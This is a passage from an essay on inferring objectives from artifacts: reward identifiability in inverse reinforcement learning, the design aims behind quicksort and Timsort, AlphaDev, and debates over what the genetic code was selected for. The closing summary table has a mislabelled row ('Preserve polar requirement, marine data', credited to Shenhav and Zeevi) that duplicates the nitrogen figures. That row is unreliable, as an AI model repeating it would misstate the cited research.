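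The experimenter then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state. It can stay there forever, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter finds where the state lies between the worst and the best. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). Afterwards the reward is known up to its scale and an added constant. No number of experiments can rule out the all-zero reward, since an agent with no preferences might behave in any way.

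Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in a 10 × 10 grid with movable walls, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they inferred the rewards from a single maze, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best of the many combinations of maze and selection rule they tried.

Observing the noisy agent in two environments is usually enough to identify its reward up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove this for two environments with different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. In the two-state world, an agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about the next reward, so its choices show how much more reward one action gives than the other in each state. An agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.9 also takes into account where each action leads. Subtracting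 the difference in immediate reward from the preference shown by this second agent's choices gives the difference in value between the two states, and the formula for f then determines everything except the constant.

| What the observer sees | What remains open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy in one environment | every entry of the reward, within inequalities |
| A noisy policy of known form in one environment | one number per state |
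| Noisy policies of known form in two sufficiently different environments | one constant |
| A perfect agent with a reward on states, in any environment the experimenter chooses | scale, one constant, and whether the agent has any preferences |

Without such variety, a reward inferred in one environment may be useless in the next. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the first environment perfectly may take any average value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. In the two-state world, "stay" never moves the agent, so nothing constrains the reward for slipping from state 2 to state 1 while trying to stay, but that reward matters if the floor becomes slippery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent,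 the inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if it is not fully identified.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly sets a weaker goal for games between several agents, which is to find a reward that leads a player to nearly the same best responses as the true reward. Observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find even such a reward.

All these experiments need an agent that finds a new optimal policy for each environment, which most artifacts do not do. A finished policy in an unfamiliar maze follows its old rule, so if we applied the inequality we would mistake its errors for preferences. An agent that does replan reveals its own reward, which is a mesa-objective and may differ from the base objective that produced the agent. To learn about the base objective, we would have to rerun the optimisation process with the same reward in a new environment,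 or find a case where this has already happened.

### Sets of policies that no reward picks out

A reward that depends on actions can make any single policy optimal by giving 1 whenever the agent follows that policy and 0 otherwise. An artifact type, however, is a set of policies, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that often no Markov reward makes exactly the policies in such a set optimal. A Markov reward depends on the current step and not on the history before it.

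One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, and no Markov reward ranks those four above all others. The two-state world has a smaller version, in which the acceptable policies are "always stay" and "always switch", and the agent may start in either state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two mixed policies are optimal too. We also can't make one acceptable policy best and the other second best. A suboptimal policy can always be improved by changing its action in a single state, and that change would turn the second acceptable policy into a mixed policy that ranks above it.

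Some failures occur simply because two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Such policies earn the same total under every reward, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also notes in its summary of these results.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares how often each state is visited by the acceptable policies and by policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, then solves a set of linear inequalities in polynomial time. They ran it on random sets of policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works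 in all of them.

Such a type can still have an explanation outside the class. For example, a history-dependent reward function could reward the agent for repeating its last action. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. A class this large has the same weakness as the controller costs with cross terms.

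### When the planner is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into a policy, whether perfectly or with noise of a known form. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It defines the planner as a function p that maps a reward R to a policy. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

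For the agent that goes to state 2 and stays there, at least three kinds of pair fit:

- a rational planner with a reward that favours state 2;
- an anti-rational planner, which makes the reward as small as possible, with a reward that favours state 1;
- a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero.

The last kind works with any reward, so the policy alone does not constrain R. Adding environments does not help as it did before, because the planner may behave differently in each. An assistant that tries to serve such an agent has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible.

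Preferring the simplest pair does not resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Any pair that fits contains enough information to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair with the fixed planner and zero reward consists of the policy plus a few instructions, so it is close to this minimum. The pair with a greedy planner and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does is also close to it. Negating both the planner and the reward turns the true pair into its opposite and adds almost no complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

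This has been proved for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. The claim that the true pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments. A realistic account of a person has to state how large each bias is. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes these choices, but not the judgment that they are mistakes. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. If the conjecture is false, the true pair would only be as simple as its rivals, so simplicity would still not single it out.

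Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs remain simple even when the measure counts running time, given a mild assumption about how planners read rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but not new ones that split the policy between the planner and the reward. The pair with both signs reversed would also meet this requirement whenever the true pair does.

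Evidence from inside the agent could help identify its goal. In an appendix, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls to take his money. Another estimates from Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose, and calls to flatter him. Someone who could read the code would see that the programs have opposite goals, even though they act the same way in this hand. But the reader would have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and the neurons in a neural network don't have labels.

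Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions.

### Two candidates for the missing assumption

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that can serve as one reply. Roughly, it favours a utility function that has a short description and on which few policies, especially few simple ones, score as well as the agent's. A simplified version that counts all policies equally is enough to test the measure on the degenerate pairs.

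An agent that can move from any of ten states to any other, or stay where it is, has 10¹⁰ possible policies, so naming one takes 33.2 bits. Suppose the agent always goes straight to state 4 and stays there. The goal "be in state 4" takes 3.3 bits to name, and only this policy is optimal for it, so the goal explains 33.2 bits and saves 29.9. A zero reward explains nothing, since every policy does equally well. A reward that gives 1 whenever the agent acts as the policy does takes 33.2 bits to name, so it saves nothing. Every other policy does better under the reversed reward, so that reward explains nothing either. The measure rejects all the degenerate pairs, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's rule rejected the made-to-measure objective for √2.

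The measure does so by giving credit only for scoring high, which assumes that the agent tries to maximise something. It therefore supplies a normative assumption and does not refute the theorem. The assumption is plausible for a competent agent, but less so for a biased one. Suppose that the agent goes straight to state 4 from everywhere except state 3, where it goes through state 7 first. If the detour is a mistake, 73 policies score at least as well on the simple goal, so that goal explains 27.0 bits and saves 23.7. If the detour is a preference, a reward with a suitable bonus for it explains all 33.2 bits but takes about 9.5 bits to name, so it also saves 23.7. The two accounts therefore tie, if we ignore the bits needed to state the size of the bonus.

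A systematic bias breaks the tie in favour of the wrong reward. If the agent detours through state 7 from each of the other four odd-numbered states, a short rule describes all four detours, while more than 100,000 policies do at least as well on the simple goal. The reward that includes the detours now saves more bits, so the measure treats the bias as part of the agent's goal. Human biases are often systematic in this way.

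The other candidate is knowledge of the process that selected the agent. Wentworth's selection theorems are of interest partly because people hope they will supply assumptions for learning values from behaviour. For an artifact theorem, the planner is the selection process itself, and we often know that it favours higher scores, which rules out the anti-rational planner. We can also test for the fixed planner in many training processes by rerunning them with a different reward and seeing whether the product changes.

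The same knowledge is much less useful for learning what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss redefining human biases as good use of limited computation in an ancestral environment. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would require assuming that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they think is certainly false. Their objection concerns the agent's own goals, so it is not an argument against using the process to infer the base objective.

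Knowing that a process maximises is not enough to identify even its base objective, because the shaped rewards and the other equivalent rewards all remain possible. The observer also has to know which policies the process could have chosen. An agent that always stays supports the conclusion that R(1) = R(2) only if the process also produced variants that could switch. Otherwise, always staying was the only candidate, and it is optimal for every reward.

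## Quicksort and the aims of its design

Sorting algorithms are a good place to try inferring an objective from a product, because we can count exactly the resources they use and we know many of the alternatives. With quicksort, which DragonGod gives as an example of an artifact, we can also check the inference against the designer's own account, since the British computer scientist C. A. R. (Tony) Hoare explained several times how he came to invent it.

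### How quicksort works

Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, and moves smaller items to the pivot's left and larger ones to its right. It then does the same to each side, until no part has more than one item. *Implementing Quicksort Programs* (Sedgewick, 1978) starts with a version that takes the first item as the pivot and moves two pointers inwards from the ends.

In the list 4 7 1 6 2 5 3, the pivot is 4. The left pointer stops at 7, which is larger than the pivot, the right pointer stops at 3, which is smaller, and the program swaps them. The pointers next stop at 6 and 2, and swapping them gives 4 3 1 2 6 5 7. Then the pointers cross, so the program swaps the pivot with the last of the smaller items, which gives 2 3 1 4 6 5 7. The 4 is now in its final place, and the program still has to sort 2 3 1 and 6 5 7.

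### Counting comparisons

An obvious guess is that the designer wanted to make as few comparisons as possible. Any method that learns the order only by comparing pairs of items needs a certain minimum number of comparisons. We can draw such a method as a decision tree, in which each comparison is a fork with two branches and each path ends in one rearrangement of the list. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, and each needs a different rearrangement and so its own path. A tree with at most k comparisons on any path has at most 2ᵏ ends, so k must be at least lg(n!), where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For example, three items have six possible orders and two comparisons can separate only four, so some orders need a third. The average number of comparisons over all orders can't be lower than lg(n!) either.

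Merge sort comes close to this limit. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. If quicksort compares the pivot once with every other item, it needs 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n comparisons on average, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/n. In the worst case the pivot is always the smallest or largest item left, and the count rises to n(n − 1)/2.

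| 1,000 items | Comparisons, random order | Comparisons, worst case | Items written, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | about 8,530 | 8,530 | – |
| Merge sort | at most 8,977 | 8,977 | 9,976 |
| Quicksort | 10,986 on average | 499,500 | about 4,800 on average |

Merge sort makes fewer comparisons than quicksort, both on average and in the worst case. If merge sort was among the candidates, neither minimising the average number of comparisons nor minimising the worst-case number can be the whole objective.

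### Movement, memory and code

The last column of the table suggests that quicksort was also meant to move few items. Merge sort writes every item again at each level of merging, whereas quicksort leaves many items where they are, and each of its swaps usually moves two items to the correct side of the pivot. Suppose the objective is to minimise the number of comparisons plus w times the number of items written. For 1,000 items in random order, quicksort has a lower total than merge sort if w is more than about 0.4. Within this small class of objectives, choosing quicksort over merge sort therefore implies that the designer gave writing an item at least about 0.4 times the weight of a comparison.

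That was realistic on early machines. Hoare's 1962 paper on quicksort gives times for the National-Elliott 405, sorting six-word items by a one-word key. Moving an item therefore meant copying six words, while a comparison involved only the keys. For 1,000 items, quicksort took 3 minutes 8 seconds and merge sort 4 minutes 48 seconds, although merge sort makes fewer comparisons.

Memory could explain the choice equally well. Merge sort needs room for a second copy of the items, and the 405 did not have enough to merge-sort 1,500 of them. Quicksort works within the original list. Partitioning the items into a second array would be easier and could keep equal items in their original order, but Taylor University's *Quicksort* advises that this isn't worthwhile.

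While quicksort sorts one side of the pivot, it has to keep a record of the other, and on an unlucky list of 1,000 items it could have almost 1,000 parts waiting to be sorted. Sedgewick reports that Hoare pointed out that sorting the shorter side first keeps the number of waiting parts below lg n, which is about ten here. The order has no effect on the comparisons or swaps, so a designer who insists on sorting the shorter side first must care about memory.

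Quicksort and merge sort both scan their data in sequence, so locality, the use of neighbouring memory locations one after another, does not explain a preference for quicksort over merge sort. Locality does favour quicksort over heapsort, which needs almost no extra memory and has a good worst case but jumps between distant positions. Heapsort appeared only after quicksort, however, so Hoare cannot have rejected it. *Sorting and Proving* (2022) points out that careful versions of quicksort nearly always avoid the slow cases, and then beat both merge sort and heapsort.

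Short code is another possible aim, as the basic program fits in about a dozen lines. Whoever chose the first item as pivot presumably expected lists in random order, because a list that is already in order is a worst case for that pivot. Sorting 1,000 such items takes 499,500 comparisons. Hoare suggested a random pivot, which makes the worst case very unlikely for any input.

### Hoare's account

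Hoare invented quicksort as a visiting student in Moscow, after the National Physical Laboratory in Britain offered him a job working on computer translation of Russian into English. He told Bowen (2006), in *Oral History of Sir Antony Hoare*, that the dictionary was stored on magnetic tape in alphabetical order and took several minutes to read through. If the computer first sorted the words of a sentence alphabetically, it could look them all up in one pass.

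Hoare first thought of the method now called bubble sort, which goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. He rejected it as too slow, and quicksort was his second idea. He told Bowen that he knew nothing about existing sorting methods.

So his aim was speed, but he did not consider merge sort, although it already existed. The argument from comparisons therefore fails for the choice he made. *Happy birthday Quicksort* (Freiberger, 2021) explains that bubble sort needs up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 1,000 items that is 499,500, the same as quicksort's worst case, so worst-case comparisons give no reason to prefer either. On average, bubble sort needs about 496,000 and quicksort 10,986. This difference is enough to explain why he preferred quicksort. We don't need to assume that he cared about memory, and bubble sort uses even less memory than quicksort.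 By Yudkowsky's measure, picking the better of two candidates is one bit of optimisation.

No one would guess from the algorithm that quicksort was first intended for sorting the words of single sentences. For a sentence of 20 different words, quicksort averages 71 comparisons and bubble sort needs at most 190, a much smaller advantage than quicksort has on long lists. On very short lists, quicksort isn't the best choice. Sedgewick recommends leaving parts of up to about nine items to insertion sort, which puts each item into its place among those already sorted.

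Hoare does mention memory in his account of what happened next. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1980), he recalled that his first task at the computer maker Elliott Brothers was to program Shellsort, a fast method that Donald Shell had just invented. He told his boss that he had a method that would usually be faster without taking much extra memory. His boss bet him sixpence that he had not, and lost. By his account, Hoare already had the method before the bet. PC Gamer's March 2026 obituary, *Turing Award winner Tony Hoare, computing pioneer who invented the Quicksort algorithm*, instead says he invented quicksort for the bet, which would make beating Shellsort the objective.

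The lecture also rules out short code as an aim. The modern program is short because it uses recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and Hoare did not yet have that language feature. He found quicksort very difficult to explain until he learned about recursion in 1961, on a course about the programming language ALGOL 60. Stanford University (2008) adds that he had failed to write it in Mercury Autocode, the only language he knew when he invented it.

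People have since kept quicksort for their own reasons. Sedgewick recommended it in 1978 because it could be up to twice as fast as its nearest competitors on files that fit in memory. The mathematics magazine Plus quotes Hoare as saying that it has become a textbook example of recursion and of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Students who learn quicksort today may never use it on a real list, so its survival in textbooks is not evidence that it is fast.

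### Timsort and the lists it expects

Tim Peters wrote Timsort as Python's standard sorting routine and announced it in *Sorting* (2002) as a method that does very well on lightly disordered lists. It is a merge sort that begins by finding runs, which are stretches of the list that are already in order or strictly descending. It reverses the descending runs and uses insertion sort to extend short runs to a minimum length, which is between 32 and 64 for all but small lists. It then merges neighbouring runs in an order chosen to keep their lengths balanced.

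Looking for runs makes little sense if every order is equally likely, because long runs are then very rare. It helps when the input has long runs, because the lower bound on the comparisons needed to sort it is then much smaller. Munro and Wild (2018), in *Nearly-Optimal Mergesorts*, count the orders that remain possible once the runs are known. If the runs have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, the bound drops from lg(n!) to lg(n!) minus the sum of the lg(Lᵢ!). For 1,000 items in two runs of 500, it drops from 8,530 comparisons to 995, and an ordinary merge needs at most 999.

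We can therefore infer that Peters expected some lists to be partly sorted, and his design notes confirm this. In *python/dist/src/Objects listsort.txt*, filed under the username tim_one (2002), he says the strongest argument for the method is his belief that real lists very often have some order to exploit.

The algorithm alone would not support "very often", because looking for runs adds so few comparisons. In the tests that tim_one reports, Timsort used 19,621,100 comparisons on 1,048,576 random items, only 162,344 above the lower bound on the average for any comparison sort. On a list of the same length that is already sorted, Timsort needs 1,048,575 comparisons, while a plain merge sort needs about 10.5 million. The search for runs therefore reduces the total number of comparisons even if only one list in fifty is already sorted and the rest are random.

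Other details show that Peters wanted the sort to be stable, meaning that equal items keep their original order. Timsort never merges two runs that have a third between them, even when doing so would balance the lengths better, and it accepts a descending run only if no two of its items are equal. Both rules restrict the program, but breaking either could put equal items in the wrong order. Java's library uses Timsort for objects, which need a stable sort, and a version of quicksort for plain numbers, because equal numbers can't be told apart.

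Timsort also seems to balance comparisons and movement differently from quicksort. Its notes describe comparisons as slow in Python, while moving an item only copies a pointer. Peters accepted more movement than in Python's previous routine in exchange for fewer comparisons. He also accepted that the program may need temporary space for half as many pointers as there are items.

Timsort's rule for choosing which runs to merge is a compromise rather than an optimum. Munro and Wild cite a proof that on some inputs it does at least 1.5 times the necessary merging. They also report that the original version of the rule contained a mistake, which went unnoticed until other researchers tried to formally verify the Java version. An observer who assumed the original rule was optimal would look for an objective that favours the mistake.

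Munro and Wild designed Powersort to choose a nearly optimal merging order. The work of merging is the sum, over all runs, of the run's length times the number of merges it goes through, so long runs should go through few merges. This is the same problem as arranging a search tree so that frequently sought entries are near the top, and Powersort adapts a known method for such trees without storing the whole tree. According to Wikipedia's *Timsort*, Python has used this merging rule since version 3.11. More recently, the developers of CPython, the standard version of Python, have let the minimum run length vary slightly within a list, so that merges of random data are as even as possible. They therefore still care about random lists, though the method gains most on partly sorted ones.

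### Algorithms from an automated search

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that produces sorting routines whose objective is on record. AlphaDev builds a routine one processor instruction at a time and receives a reward for correct and fast code. For routines that sort a fixed number of items, the researchers used the number of instructions as a stand-in for running time. For routines that accept varying numbers of items, they measured running time directly, because branches make the length of the code a poor guide to its speed.

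AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version the researchers compared it with. The human version computes the smallest of three values, A, B and C, although an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. AlphaDev's routine computes only the smaller of A and B. Both routines make three comparisons, the minimum for three items, so a cost that counts only comparisons can't explain the difference. A cost based on instruction count could explain it, as could one based on running time if the extra instruction takes any time, so we can't tell from the routine alone which of the two the researchers used.

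AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over larger programs. A language model proposes changes to the code, and an evaluation program written by the user scores each result. One algorithm it found multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. This saving is evidence that the score counted multiplications rather than running time, which also depends on additions and on moving data. AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The evaluation scored how well the rule used the machines, but AlphaEvolve's developers also valued the rule because engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and debug it.

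## The genetic code and the rival accounts of what it was selected for

The genetic code has no inventor who can explain why it was made, as Hoare could for quicksort. According to *Early Fixation of an Optimal Genetic Code* (Freeland, Knight and colleagues, 2000), the code arose before the last common ancestor of all living things, through forces that remain obscure. If other codes competed with it, they left no trace. Biologists therefore compare it with computer-generated codes and look for objectives on which it does unusually well. They have found several, and disagree about which of them, if any, natural selection favoured.

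### A table with 64 entries

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and cells build nearly all of them from the same 20 kinds. A gene specifies their order in a four-letter alphabet, written U, C, A and G in the RNA copy that the cell translates. A molecular machine called the ribosome reads this copy in groups of three letters, called codons. Each codon stands for an amino acid or for "stop", which ends the chain. Almost all organisms use the standard genetic code, which assigns 61 of the 4³ = 64 codons to amino acids and three to stop.

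Most amino acids have several codons, which usually differ only in the third letter. Similar amino acids also tend to have similar codons, so small errors often do little damage. UUU, for example, stands for phenylalanine. Changing its third letter gives either phenylalanine again or leucine, which has a similar affinity for water. Such an error can come from a mutation in the gene or from a ribosome misreading the codon. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Carl Woese suggested that the code had evolved to limit the harm from misreading.

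### One better code in a million

Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, tested the idea against random codes. They made each one by keeping the standard code's blocks of codons, leaving the stop codons in place, and randomly reassigning the 20 amino acids among the other 20 blocks.

Freeland and Hurst scored a code by averaging the scores of all possible one-letter changes to its codons, ignoring changes to and from stop codons. The score for each change was the squared difference in polar requirement, a measure of an amino acid's affinity for water, between the intended amino acid and its replacement. A change to a synonymous codon scored zero.

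The last version of the test weighted each squared difference by roughly how often ribosomes make that mistake, based on laboratory measurements. Transitions are mistakes between U and C or between A and G, and all other mistakes are transversions.

| Weight | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transversion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Phenylalanine has a polar requirement of 5.0 and serine has one of 7.5. Misreading UUU as UCU, a transition in the second letter, replaces phenylalanine with serine and so contributes 0.5 × 2.5², or about 3.1. The other eight possible mistakes in UUU together contribute about 0.2.

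With equal weights for all errors, 114 of a million random codes had a lower error score than the standard code. With the weights in the table, only one did. It scored 2.61, compared with 2.63 for the standard code and an average of 7.63 for the random codes.

Freeland and Hurst cautioned that the data on misreading were limited, and *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* calls their weights "rather crude". Freeland and Hurst also ran a separate test that relied less on exact weights. As they increased the weight on transitions at all three positions, the standard code's advantage over random codes grew until transitions counted about three times as much as transversions, and then shrank. Measured ratios of transition to transversion mutations range from 1.7 to 5. Of 15 codes that had beaten the standard code under equal weights, only one still did at a weight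 of three or more.

### How far the optimisation went

If one code in a million is better than the standard code, the standard code has 19.9 bits of optimisation power. This figure is rough because it rests on a single better code. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 6 in a million, or about 17 to 25 bits. There are 20! ways to place 20 amino acids in 20 blocks, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so a unique best code would score 61 bits. At one in a million, more than two trillion of these codes would be better than the standard code.

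Bits measure how rare such a good code is, but not how much better a code could be. For that, Novozhilov and Koonin (2009), in *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, use a minimisation percentage:

MP = (average cost − cost of the code) / (average cost − lowest possible cost).

An average random code scores 0% and the best possible code scores 100%. The standard code scores above 65% on Freeland and Hurst's figures, because the lowest possible error value cannot be negative.

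Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, studied how a code might improve through small swaps between codon blocks. They found a rugged landscape with many peaks of different heights, at which no single swap improves the code. The standard code lies roughly halfway up a peak of moderate height. They concluded that the standard code is a random code that evolution only partly optimised for robustness to translation errors.

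Francis Crick's "frozen accident" theory gives a reason the process might have stopped there. Once cells depended on many proteins, reassigning a codon would have altered many of them at once, and most such changes would have been harmful. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, point out that the theory explains why the code stayed the same but doesn't establish whether its original assignments were accidental.

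### Which codes were available

Shuffling amino acids among fixed codon blocks assumes that evolution could not have used other blocks. In *Some mathematical refinements concerning error minimization in the genetic code* (2009), Buhrman, van der Gulik and colleagues call it strongly misleading to compare the standard code only with codes made this way. They used the wobble rules, which describe how loosely the cell's decoding molecules pair with a codon's third letter, to define a space of about 5.9 × 10⁴⁵ codes. Under a modified error measure, the standard code stood out more as the space grew. If the only requirement is that each amino acid and "stop" has at least one codon, Seo and colleagues count about 10⁸⁴ codes, so a unique best code would score about 280 bits.

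The standard code looks better when compared with a larger set of alternative codes, partly because many of the added codes lack its blocks of codons that differ only in the third letter and encode the same amino acid. These blocks make many third-letter errors harmless, but selection need not have produced them. Ribosomes have trouble distinguishing some third letters, so codes that depend on the distinction may never have been workable. Including such codes in the comparison would inflate the standard code's score.

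If the space also includes codes that leave out amino acids, the objective reaches its minimum, zero, when a code assigns all 61 codons to the same amino acid. Such a code could not build working proteins, so Seo and colleagues added a second objective, matching each amino acid's share of the codons to its share of the proteins that cells make. They found that the standard code lies close to the best available trade-offs between the two objectives. However, it is a local optimum only when the second objective has little weight. With more weight on that objective, changing a single codon can improve the code.

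### Choosing the cost after seeing the code

Freeland and Hurst chose polar requirement because it had given the strongest result of the four amino acid properties tested in an earlier study by David Haig and Hurst. This choice makes the code look more optimised than it would under a property picked in advance. Naming one of four properties takes 2 bits, so the simplest correction reduces the score from about 20 bits to about 18.

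That correction is small, but later researchers had many more properties to choose from. The AAindex database lists 553. If a random code were tested on 553 unrelated properties, its best result would typically look like a one-in-553 chance, or about 9 bits. Researchers can also choose the error weights, whether to square the differences, and which codes to compare. All these choices are hard to correct for because nobody has a full list of the alternatives that people tried or would have tried.

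The result depends on the cost function. *Optimality of the genetic code with respect to protein stability* accounted for how common each amino acid is and based its cost function on estimated changes in protein stability. It found no better code among 100 million random ones, which suggests at least 25 bits. Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, grouped amino acids by seven properties at once and counted the mutations that stay within a group. On this measure, 5.48% of random codes were at least as robust as the standard code, which gives it only 4.2 bits.

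Some measures used to score genetic codes already contain information about the standard code. Biologists can estimate how similar two amino acids are from how often one replaces the other in related proteins. But replacements that need only one letter change under the standard code happen more often, so the standard code will tend to score well on a measure derived from replacement frequencies. Seo and colleagues avoid such measures for this reason.

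Seo and colleagues still use the code to choose between absolute and squared differences in polar requirement. With absolute differences, the standard code is a local optimum if third-letter transitions have a weight of more than about 4.2, while squared differences require a weight of about 214. Measured ratios for mutations suggest a weight between 4.9 and 8.1, so they prefer absolute differences. This is a reasonable way to infer the cost function if we already know the code is a local optimum. But this means the code's local optimality under absolute differences is no longer independent evidence that selection optimised it.

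Wnętrzak, Błażej and colleagues (2018), in *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, tried to make the choice of amino acid properties less arbitrary. They sorted more than 500 measures of these properties into eight clusters, took one from each, and optimised codes for all eight together. On these measures, the standard code is much more robust than random codes but falls well short of the best codes they found. This supports partial optimisation without relying on polar requirement alone.

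### Other objectives

Itzkovitz and Alon (2007), in *The genetic code is nearly optimal for allowing additional information*, asked how much room the code leaves for other signals inside genes, such as sites where regulatory proteins bind. They generated alternative codes by swapping letters throughout the table, separately at each of the three positions. This gives 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152 codes, including the standard one, because the wobble rules allow only two arrangements at the third position. Each amino acid has the same number of codons in every code, and all the codes tolerate misreading equally well if all changes at a given position are equally likely.

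The difference comes from the stop codons. If AAA were a stop codon, no gene could contain the sequence AAAAA, because a ribosome would read AAA somewhere in it whichever letter it started from. The real stop codons, UAA, UAG and UGA, don't overlap with themselves or one another in this way. When shifted by a letter, they overlap with codons for common amino acids. Only 1% of the alternative codes accommodate the fifth of nine-letter sequences that are hardest to include in a gene as well as the standard code does.

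The same feature helps after a frameshift, when a ribosome slips by one letter and starts producing a useless chain. With the standard code, the ribosome meets a stop codon after 15 codons on average, compared with 23 for the average alternative, and only 0.7% of the alternatives stop it sooner. Across the 1,152 codes, the ability to stop early and the ability to carry additional signals have a correlation of 0.8. Itzkovitz and Alon suggest that selection may have favoured early stopping, which would have been useful before cells had many additional signals, and that the capacity to carry those signals was a side effect.

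Shenhav and Zeevi (2020) proposed in *Resource conservation manifests in the genetic code* that the code limits how much nitrogen and carbon mutations add to proteins. Both elements are scarce in much of the ocean. A mutation from CCA to CGA, for example, replaces proline with arginine and adds three nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. They calculated the average number of atoms a mutation adds, using codon and mutation frequencies from marine microbes, and compared the standard code with a million codes made by shuffling the first two letters of the codons. Only 1.4% did as well on nitrogen, 1.2% on carbon, and 128 in a million on the two combined.

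Rozhoňová and Payne (2021), in *Little Evidence the Standard Genetic Code Is Optimized for Resource Conservation*, repeated the test with ten ways of generating random codes. Only one consistently supported optimization for nitrogen conservation. Shenhav and Zeevi's shuffling keeps the number of codons for each amino acid, whereas permuting amino acids among codon blocks can give nitrogen-rich amino acids fewer codons, so that fewer mutations add nitrogen. The carbon result was more robust, but larger amino acids contain more carbon. The standard code is not unusual in saving carbon when compared with random codes that preserve amino acid size at least as well as it does.

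Xu and Zhang (2021), in *Is the Genetic Code Optimized for Resource Conservation?*, object that the measure of resource use leaves out mutations that reduce the use of nitrogen or carbon. If all codons are equally common and each mutation is as likely as its reverse, the nitrogen gained when CCA mutates to CGA is offset by the nitrogen lost when CGA mutates to CCA. The average change is then zero for every code, which makes net saving a trivial objective. Counting only the increases gives half the average absolute change, which is low whenever neighbouring codons encode amino acids with similar nitrogen content. Minimising it is therefore another form of error minimisation, with nitrogen in place of polar requirement. Xu and Zhang also found that the measure wrongly included mutations involving stop codons. After correcting both problems, they found no evidence that the code saves either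 element.

Robustness might also affect evolvability, the ability of mutations to produce useful changes. Some biologists expected robust codes to hinder adaptation by limiting the variety of amino acids a mutation can reach, while others expected them to help because small changes are more often improvements than large ones. Rozhoňová and colleagues tested this with six data sets covering four proteins, which record how well a protein works with nearly every combination of amino acids at a few sites. An evolving protein can get stuck at a peak, a variant that every one-letter change makes worse, so they counted the peaks under each of 100,000 permuted codes.

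More robust codes tended to produce fewer peaks, but the relationship was weak. For GB1, a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, the correlation was −0.14. Only 0.037% of the random codes produced as few peaks for GB1 as the standard code did. In the other five data sets the share ranged from 2.3% to 57%, so the code's apparent optimality depends heavily on the choice of protein.

| Objective | Source | Comparison codes | Share at least as good | Bits |
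|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve polar requirement, weighted errors | Freeland and Hurst | amino acids permuted | 0.0001% | 19.9 |
| Preserve polar requirement, equal errors | Freeland and Hurst | amino acids permuted | 0.0114% | 13.1 |
| Preserve polar requirement, marine data | Shenhav and Zeevi | first two letters shuffled | 1.4% | 6.2 |
| Preserve seven properties | Rozhoňová and colleagues | amino acids permuted | 5.48% | 4.2 |
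| Stop early after a frameshift | Itzkovitz and Alon | letters swapped at each position | 0.7% | 7.2 |
| Leave room for hard nine-letter signals | Itzkovitz and Alon | letters swapped at each position | 1% | 6.6 |
| Avoid added nitrogen, marine data | Shenhav and Zeevi | first two letters shuffled | 1.4% | 6.2 |
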